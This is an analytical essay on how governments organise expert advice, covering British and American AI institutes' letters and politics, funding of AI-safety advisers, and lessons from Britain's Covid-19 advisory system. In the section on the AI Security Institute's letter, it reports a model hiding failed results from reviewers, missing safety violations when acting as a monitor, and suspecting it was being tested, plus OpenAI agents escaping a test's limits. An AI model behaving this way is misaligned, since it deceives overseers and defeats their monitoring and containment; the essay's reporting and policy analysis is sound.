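In autumn 2026, Britain's Council for Science and Technology sent a letter on foreign dependence, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) sent one on loss of control. Each topic matched the body's mandate, but the mandates don't fully explain how either letter came about.

The Council for Science and Technology normally reports to the prime minister, but it sent this letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*, he was already responsible for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build or control the AI it relies on. CNA does not say whether he asked for the letter. The council's record of a meeting in late 2025 shows that its members considered proposals for 2026 projects, so the idea may have come from them.

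The Council for Science and Technology had thought about AI in this way for over a year. Its *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) made six recommendations about training, finance and infrastructure. Ministers had adopted a similar aim by April 2026, when they launched a £500 million fund for British AI companies, partly to give the country "greater sovereign capability", according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026).

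Industry used much the same language. In September, executives from firms including BT, Leonardo and the AI developer Cosine asked the government for at least £20 billion of support over five years. They wrote that Britain "risks becoming a customer" without a plan (ITPro, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). A few weeks later the council warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer".

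Some of the signatories' firms could profit from such spending, but the similar wording doesn't prove that they influenced the council. Both groups had seen the same events. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that British and European users lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, after the United States imposed export controls. Someone trained in almost any field could have concluded from this that dependence was a problem.

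The council does sometimes warn about hazards. In October 2025 its members wrote to the prime minister about adapting to climate change. They may have left the control of AI to AISI because the institute was already working on it, much as the International AI Safety Report left some subjects to the UN panel.

### What the institute told the prime minister

In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They feared that development could speed up just as people became less able to monitor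 it.

Some of their evidence came from companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Nobody had independently audited either figure. The figures measure different things, and neither shows how much faster the research went.

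AISI also ran its own test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model was the reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of transcripts, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. This is a problem for developers who plan to have models check each other's work. In 85 per cent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

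The institute's expertise probably shaped this evidence more than it shaped the choice of problem, which the institute's mandate had largely settled. Unlike a machine-learning researcher, an economist probably wouldn't know how to test whether a model overlooks violations in a transcript.

The letter is dated the day before Burnham appeared before a committee of MPs. 10 Downing Street said that it had briefed him on the growing risks and that he had asked the institute to publish it, but not who had proposed writing it. The letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) appeared on the government's website that afternoon. Burnham promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wanted governments to agree on four guardrails:

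- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept away from people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is a very demanding success criterion, because AISI had just told Burnham that nobody knew how to guarantee what its opening words require. The third describes work AISI already does, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget had put another £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI and improving cyber-defences. AISI therefore didn't need the letter to justify that money, but it has an interest in governments still seeing control as a central problem.

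Burnham told the MPs about the institute's uncertainty, but in his office's statement he said, without that qualification, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The council's letter received much less attention, and the government did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Both letters came from official advisers, so their scientific standing can't explain why the prime minister built an international campaign around only one of them.

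### From safety to security in Britain

Ministers can also change what an institution works on without replacing its staff. The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Our fourth progress report*. The change came with a decision not to focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

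The institute's tests had already covered much of this. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models for their cyber-security, chemistry and biology abilities, the weaknesses in their safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously. Ministers did not exclude loss of control either. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A machine-learning researcher could study either biased models or uncontrollable ones, and it was ministers who decided that the institute would leave out bias.

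Politics is a weaker explanation for why loss of control stayed on the agenda, because the concern lasted under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham. The institute's staff may share the values and causal beliefs that Haas saw in an epistemic community, but events also gave them reasons to worry. By December 2025, according to DSIT, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, and MPs asked Narayan about this in September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). An adviser from almost any field might reasonably have been more alarmed by November 2026 than a year earlier.

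Burnham also moved the institute closer to his own office. In July 2026 he broke up the science department and created an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The taskforce reports to the prime minister and took over responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The institute can probably now get a warning to the prime minister more easily, but its staff could also become more cautious about contradicting him in public. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) had more trouble reaching them, and complained to de Zoete in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

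### The American institute stops publishing

The American institute changed more. President Joe Biden's administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI.

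By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress started asking why the centre no longer released its safety reports on particular AI systems. Two former officials said anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

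Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. It has lost staff and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which may partly explain its silence. But Trump has also shown little interest in outside checks. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

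The British and American governments each set up an institute in 2023 to test AI models. Three years later the British prime minister was quoting his institute's warning to MPs, while the American institute published nothing. The scientists' training probably doesn't explain the difference, because both institutes were set up to do similar technical work.

Trump has commissioned a separate report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Associated Press reported this on 8 November but did not say when the report would be published or which risks it would cover. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026, serves on the council.

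### Who paid for the experts?

AISI grew out of a British taskforce that was originally meant to develop sovereign AI, an aim the Council for Science and Technology took up in 2026. The taskforce turned towards safety in 2023, when Ian Hogarth became its chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI" and had invested in Anthropic.

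That year, journalists investigated whether money connected to effective altruism had influenced the government. They found that donors linked to the movement supported three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Another was ARC Evals, which later became METR. Its parent organisation had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two researchers, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

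Similarly, in Washington, Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Critics worried about the taskforce's focus on existential risk as well as its independence. Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, called that focus a dangerous distraction from the harms of existing AI. Luke Kemp, who researched existential risk at Cambridge, had doubts about organisations in his own field that placed staff in government. He thought the public could not trust them as fair scholars or regulators if they had such close ties to the bodies they wanted to regulate.

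The British government denied that effective altruism had this influence and said its policy covered AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Michael Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, rejected the idea that the movement was working for AI companies. He said people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation that the industry opposed.

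The investigations showed who had received money, but not that it had changed anyone's advice. The same donors had funded three of the four partners, but this doesn't necessarily show favouritism. If those donors supported three-quarters of the organisations able to do this work, a minister choosing at random would on average have got the same result. Donors also tend to choose researchers who already share their concerns.

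Money also does not fully explain the timing. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identified as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had lobbied the government for years without getting any better at it. In March 2023 an official policy paper still treated existential risk only briefly, as a high-impact, low-probability danger. Within six months Sunak was planning a summit on AI safety. Hogarth's appointment and public interest in ChatGPT fit this sudden change better than funding that had existed for years. The funding does help explain why people with a particular view of AI were ready to advise once ministers became interested.

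### What companies know and governments don't

Governments depend on AI companies for evidence even when they pay their own scientists. Companies give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so they can refuse it, and the institute's scientists can't test a model without access. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this in the Commons.

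Outsiders also see only part of what the institute learns. Raconteur reported that AISI had tested 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them perform illicit tasks, and had found ways round the safeguards of every one. At that point AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two models. Anonymity may encourage companies to cooperate, but a hospital choosing a chatbot cannot use anonymised results to compare products.

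Researchers also need access to more than a model's answers. Sayash Kapoor, who has studied how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester might count a task as a success because the agent had booked the correct flight. Only the full record of the agent's steps would show whether it had made a serious mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators, but the companies can limit what those evaluators see or stop using them.

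Politicians and officials also move to companies. Sunak, who launched the British institute in 2023, became a senior adviser to Anthropic after he left office. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that he met the company once as prime minister, in a discussion with other companies, and may have had contact with it at larger events. It found no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job. This is some reassurance about Sunak, but a general hope of working in the industry can also influence officials, and it leaves no record linking it to a particular decision.

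On 30 November 2026, the day AISI's letter came out, AI company leaders gave similar warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the American government to be able to stop the development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train others, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

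The institute, the prime minister and two rival companies had all warned about control of AI on the same day, but their judgements were not independent. The institute had used the companies' figures, and Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier. Anthropic's claims about automated research could therefore have reached the prime minister through both his own scientists and the company's chief executive.

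The figures may be accurate, but companies also have commercial reasons to publish them. When a company says AI leads 26 per cent of its research, it is warning governments and also telling customers and investors how capable its product is. Anthropic first sold shares to the public two weeks before Amodei's essay was published.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies did. Anthropic delayed the next stage of training by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also asked for more money and support for the American testing centre, even though such a centre might embarrass it. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was not good publicity for OpenAI. The companies had more control over which evidence AISI could collect than over what it concluded.

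### Choosing whom to hear

Governments seldom decide openly which disciplines to consult. They usually appoint a leader or give the work to a department, which then recruits people with skills it already values. Trump's first AI advisers, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from technology investment. He later put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force and appointed the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, to it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that these appointments make AI safety look like a matter of national security, which needs secrecy, and draw attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An expert on discrimination with a strong case might have no obvious place to make it.

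Hogarth's British taskforce recruited Krueger as a researcher and brought in Yoshua Bengio and several national security figures as advisers. This group was a sensible choice for studying dangerous models but less suited to judging whether they were the problem that most needed the government's attention.

If the council and AISI had exchanged instructions in 2026, the institute's machine-learning researchers would probably have written about dependence, perhaps with tests comparing British models with American ones. The council would probably have written about control, with more about skills, investment and who should be in charge. If so, the mandate would have changed the problem, but much of the evidence would still have depended on the advisers' expertise.

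Exchanging instructions would not have given either body access to a model that a company refused to share, or determined who could read the results.

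## Which ways of organising advice reduce the pull of a single discipline?

Governments can change how they organise advice as well as what they ask for. Britain's advice on Covid-19 is the best-documented recent case, because a public inquiry has collected the advisers' papers and their accounts of what went wrong.

### Britain's advice on Covid-19

The main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no permanent members. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, drew up the first list of participants with SAGE's secretariat. Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, reports in *Key themes, lessons and recommendations* (2025) that SAGE met 105 times in just over two years and that more than 350 scientists contributed.

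SAGE drew on medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, but epidemic modelling was central to its advice, and most of it came from one subgroup, SPI-M-O. Leon Danon, a participant in SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that modellers from two London universities dominated the subgroup and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Vallance accepted that organisers tended to appoint people they already knew. Hallett thought that experts from more varied backgrounds might have challenged orthodox thinking and helped prevent groupthink.

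Some of the UK's advisory arrangements for Covid-19 came from planning for influenza. The behavioural subgroup, SPI-B, grew out of a subgroup set up for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Wales had no model of its own at first, so its officials used worst-case scenarios for pandemic influenza and took about 5 per cent of the UK estimates. Hallett examined such preparations in her first report, in July 2024. Better preparations would have spared the UK some of the pandemic's human and economic harm, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

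In early March 2020 SPI-M-O was slow to model a lockdown in detail, although it had the methods to do so. John Edmunds, one of its modellers, explained that he had not been sure such a radical measure would be politically acceptable. Ministers had not told the scientists clearly what they would rule out, so the modellers guessed. Epidemiologists have no special expertise in what politicians or the public will accept, but their guess affected which policies ministers could examine.

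SAGE's role did not include economic advice, which the Treasury was supposed to supply. But the Treasury had no ready-made model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. A September 2020 briefing advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. It called the lockdown's economic effects catastrophic but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without it. A month later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

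Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said that nobody could reliably predict how the virus, the restrictions and people's behaviour would affect the economy. That is a fair point, but the Treasury did not consult SPI-B about behaviour. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* describes the Treasury's analysis as much more opaque than SAGE's and questions the decision not to use models that combine an epidemic with an economy. Epidemiology may have seemed so dominant partly because ministers had no comparable economic analysis.

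### The advisers' defence and the government's response

Whitty argued that including every possible group would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and given its members less chance to challenge the science. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also defended the process as robust, but accepted that SAGE's composition could be refined. The advisers can hardly be blamed for not giving economic advice that nobody had asked them for. Hallett largely agreed, finding that SAGE had worked well and did not need fundamental change.

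Critics disagree about whether the advice was the main problem. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) argues that the government failed to adequately consider scientific evidence at critical times. If so, a broader committee might have made little difference at those times. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that Hallett did not explore why advisers had failed to challenge doubtful assumptions, such as "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions. Carl Heneghan had a stake in this argument because he was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in 2020. Hallett did link the confusion over behavioural fatigue to a lack of coordination between SPI-B and the government's own behavioural teams.

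Hallett recommended a register of experts for future emergencies, which officials would refresh through open calls. The UK Government (2026) responded that it already had a register and would improve its selection process that year. It described open calls as a "longer-term ambition" because sorting many applications would take time and money. It also promised to publish SAGE papers as soon as practicable, but left future governments free to withhold advice if publication might cause harm, which could include the advice that outsiders most needed to check.

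### Mixed membership

Adding people from other fields is the most obvious remedy. An economist or an ethicist may notice a missing cost or an unfair burden before the committee settles on its advice. Scotland's Covid-19 advisory group had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics, and Hallett thought such experts would probably have added useful evidence.

Wales brought in economists through a socio-economic subgroup set up in July 2020. Rob Orford, who chaired the main Welsh group, believed that economic advice significantly influenced its recommendations. But Hallett found little evidence that ministers in any of the four nations had received substantive economic modelling. Economists on a committee can point out missing estimates, but governments also need people to produce them.

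Members from different fields also have to work together. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described its links with the behavioural scientists as "non-existent initially". Those scientists could have helped, because epidemic modellers typically assumed that people changed their behaviour only when the rules changed. However, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson said that nobody understood changes in behaviour well enough to predict them quantitatively. Closer cooperation might therefore have clarified how uncertain the models were without making their predictions much better.

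Larger committees take longer to reach a decision, and choosing their members is also difficult. Pamuk (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, points out that organisers need to understand an issue before they can tell which perspectives are relevant, but they appoint the committee to understand it. Whoever defines the committee's purpose therefore has great influence over its advice before the first meeting.

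### A separate stage for defining the problem

A government can reduce the pull of a single discipline by having a wider group decide what question to ask before specialists start to answer it. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, does something similar. Its member states help decide an assessment's objectives, scope and outline, and it forms working groups as needed (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*).

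Scotland tried a quicker version during the pandemic. In April 2020 its government adopted a "four harms" framework, which put economic and wider social harm alongside harm to health, so ministers using it could not treat the number of infections as the whole problem. The framework did less to improve the evidence. Elizabeth Lloyd, the first minister's chief of staff, said that government teams did not always appear to hear each other, particularly about how economic harm and harm from the virus affected one another.

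Politicians can also misuse a stage like this to exclude a problem they would rather not discuss. Even well-meaning politicians may ask for too much. Vallance said that the British government often wanted more detail than the evidence could support. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which helped the scientists understand which policies were conceivable. If this had started earlier, Edmunds might not have had to guess about lockdown in March 2020. But scientists who know what officials want may drop an unwelcome option too soon. A public record of the questions and options that officials rejected would help outsiders notice this.

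### Who chooses the options?

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles an adviser can take. The table applies them to advising a minister who is thinking about closing schools during an epidemic.

| Role | What the adviser does |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Explains how the virus spreads and leaves the minister to work out what is relevant |
| Science arbiter | Answers the minister's factual question, such as how much closures would slow the spread |
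| Issue advocate | Argues for one policy, such as closing all schools |
| Honest broker | Sets out several policies and the likely effects of each |

Pamuk classes the first two as neutral advisers, who only provide information. The other two are more useful to a minister because they engage with the minister's decision, but they have to make more value judgements to do so.

An honest broker seems to be the best protection against the pull of a single discipline, but the options offered are only as broad as the knowledge and assumptions of the people who draw them up. Hallett recommended that advisers give ministers "a menu of options", yet an economist and an epidemiologist would probably draw up different lists. In early March 2020, an honest broker who thought a lockdown was politically impossible could have offered several milder policies in good faith, and the minister might never have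 noticed that a lockdown was missing.

### Published dissent

SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought this left policymakers with too few options. Pamuk suggests that scientific committees copy the United States Supreme Court, where judges who disagree with a decision publish their reasons.

Her main example is the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. After a small outbreak at an army base, the director of the Centers for Disease Control telephoned the members of an advisory committee to ask whether they would oppose vaccinating everyone within three months. None did, and President Gerald Ford approved the plan. About 40 million people were vaccinated, at a cost of $135 million, but the pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Several committee members later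 admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely. If they had written this down, Ford would have known that the committee's agreement was weaker than it looked. Written dissent can therefore reveal disagreement within a field as well as between fields.

Pamuk acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for her proposal, because few scientific committees publish dissents. She cites research that found people do not lose trust in scientific findings when scientists report uncertainty, especially when they express it in numbers. But readers may react differently when named experts contradict each other.

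To be useful, a dissent also has to include its reasons. Pouget and colleagues note that when the interim International AI Safety Report came out in 2024, Ireland's representative published a short objection that its tone was "excessively negative". Readers could tell that the panel was not unanimous, but not which evidence the representative would have weighed differently.

Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, gave the best argument for consensus. He thought a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask the chief advisers which one to believe, and so rely on one person's view. Hallett also preferred consensus in a fast-moving crisis, but wanted the minutes to record how confident the group was and why it was uncertain. Dissenters may also stay quiet to protect themselves and their families, because the author of an unpopular dissent would be an easy target.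 During the pandemic, people threatened Van-Tam's family and assaulted Whitty.

### Several independent bodies

A government can also hear from more than one committee. In spring 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who gave their advice in public and broadcast some of their meetings. Opposition parties used its reports to question the government's policies.

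Pamuk credits Independent SAGE with forcing the official group to be more open. That may be partly true, but Hallett says Vallance started the process that led to publication, and the first official papers came out on 20 March. By the end of April 2021 the government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes, according to *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. In earlier emergencies it had waited until the incident was over to publish.

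A second advisory body helps most when it does not depend on the first. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own advisory groups by the end of April 2020 but relied heavily on SAGE. Scotland's first modelling was a scaled-down version of a UK-wide model from Imperial College London, and the advice from Northern Ireland's group closely matched SAGE's.

Suppose that each of two panels has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking an important harm. If they work independently, the chance that both overlook it is

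0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

If the second panel copies the first one's assumptions half the time, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

A second panel still helps, but much less than its separate name and membership suggest. It also costs money and takes time from a limited number of experts. Most SAGE participants were unpaid and already had full-time jobs.

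### Opponents who work together

In September 2020, Johnson held a "challenge" meeting where he heard from dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Such meetings expose a leader to other views but leave the leader to judge between experts. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents themselves work out what they disagree about and which evidence would change their minds. The joint paper on beam weapons by Gregory Canavan and the chairmen of the physicists' missile-defence study somewhat resembled such a collaboration.

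The method is likely to work best for disputes about causes or forecasts, such as whether AI systems will resist correction, because opponents can look for a way to test the claim. There may be no such test when they disagree about values.

Even a well-chosen test may not bring the two sides together. Take two imaginary advisers who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe. One puts it at 20 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, and they agree to watch for a particular warning sign. The first thinks the sign has a 25 per cent chance of appearing and would then raise the estimate to 40 per cent. To be consistent, this adviser must lower it if the sign does not appear, to

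(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.40) / 0.75 ≈ 13 per cent.

The second thinks the sign has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, and would move to 4 per cent if it appears and to about 0.7 per cent if it does not. If the sign does not appear, the gap between them shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 13. If it does appear, both become more worried, but the gap grows to 36 points.

The exercise would still be useful to a government, because officials would know what to monitor and how each adviser had promised to react. But it takes a lot of time from people who may dislike each other's work, and the organisers have to choose which opponents to invite. If they invite two machine-learning researchers, the pair could resolve their differences without mentioning jobs or discrimination.

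### Three proposals for advice on AI

In 2024, before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, Pouget and colleagues argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that no single body could assess AI's risks for the whole world. They recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a narrower one every year about the most advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues thought the broad report would win political support and the narrow one would keep up with the technology.

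Governments adopted only part of this plan. There are now two assessments, but independent scientists write the UN's each year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the material on AI risks without gaining much legitimacy. The UN panel's first report still gave risks prominence, since its central warning was about safeguards, but it treated each risk more briefly than the International AI Safety Report.

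Pouget and colleagues also suggested that the two bodies should share advisers or staff, which would help them avoid gaps such as the one over copyright. Yoshua Bengio already helps lead both. But sharing people makes it less likely that one body will catch the other's mistakes.

Tony Oweke (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, was more concerned about the UN panel's relations with governments and companies. In UN negotiations on AI, he had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warned that too much government involvement can damage a panel's credibility, but that a panel with no connection to governments may produce findings they do not use.

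He also noted that the UN resolution did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. In the climate and biodiversity bodies, an assembly of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how to approve reports. Such rules matter because some of the AI panel's members work for large technology companies. But the rules would do little to correct a bias that most members share because they trained in computing. To correct that bias, the panel would need to let people from other fields help define its questions, or at least publish those people's objections.

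In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should build that consensus. Over 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and he thought it had the best chance of bringing AI scientists together and speaking for them. He saw summarising evidence as a separate task, which he wanted to leave to the International AI Safety Report. He wrote before the UN panel existed.

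A NeurIPS consensus could be very useful on questions such as whether a particular safeguard works, but it would be a poor way to decide which problems governments should tackle. Bommasani took the IPCC as his model, but the IPCC has separate working groups for the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. NeurIPS attracts people from several disciplines, but its expertise is closest to that of the physical science group. Bommasani acknowledged that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and thought it could manage the conflict of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers.

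Bommasani also warned that parallel attempts to form a consensus might fragment it. This is a problem if governments want one answer to a technical question. But two groups that reach different answers may have noticed something that a single process would have obscured. In 2007, one IPCC working group gave no figure for West Antarctica, but planners could still find a range for the ice sheets in another group's work.

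### Is broader advice too slow and too vague?

Pouget and colleagues accept that including more people makes an assessment slower and its purpose less clear. The 2025 Asilomar meeting is a good example of the second problem, since its varied participants ended up with 27 separate appeals.

Delay can be very costly in an emergency. Medley estimated that SAGE's search for consensus took at most two extra days, which Hallett considered worthwhile. If infections double every three days, then after two days there are

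2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59

times as many, an increase of 59 per cent. A government that waited two days before every decision would pay heavily for it. But the modellers' reluctance to study a lockdown also cost time, and somebody outside their group might have asked about it sooner.

A government does not need the same breadth of advice at every stage. In the invented case of the model that writes attack code, the minister could ask security engineers to start repairs immediately, while an economist and a discrimination lawyer each take a day to write one page on what the engineers' plan might miss. The minister could also set a date to review the plan. If the lawyer objected to new identity checks, officials could change them before they shut many people out.
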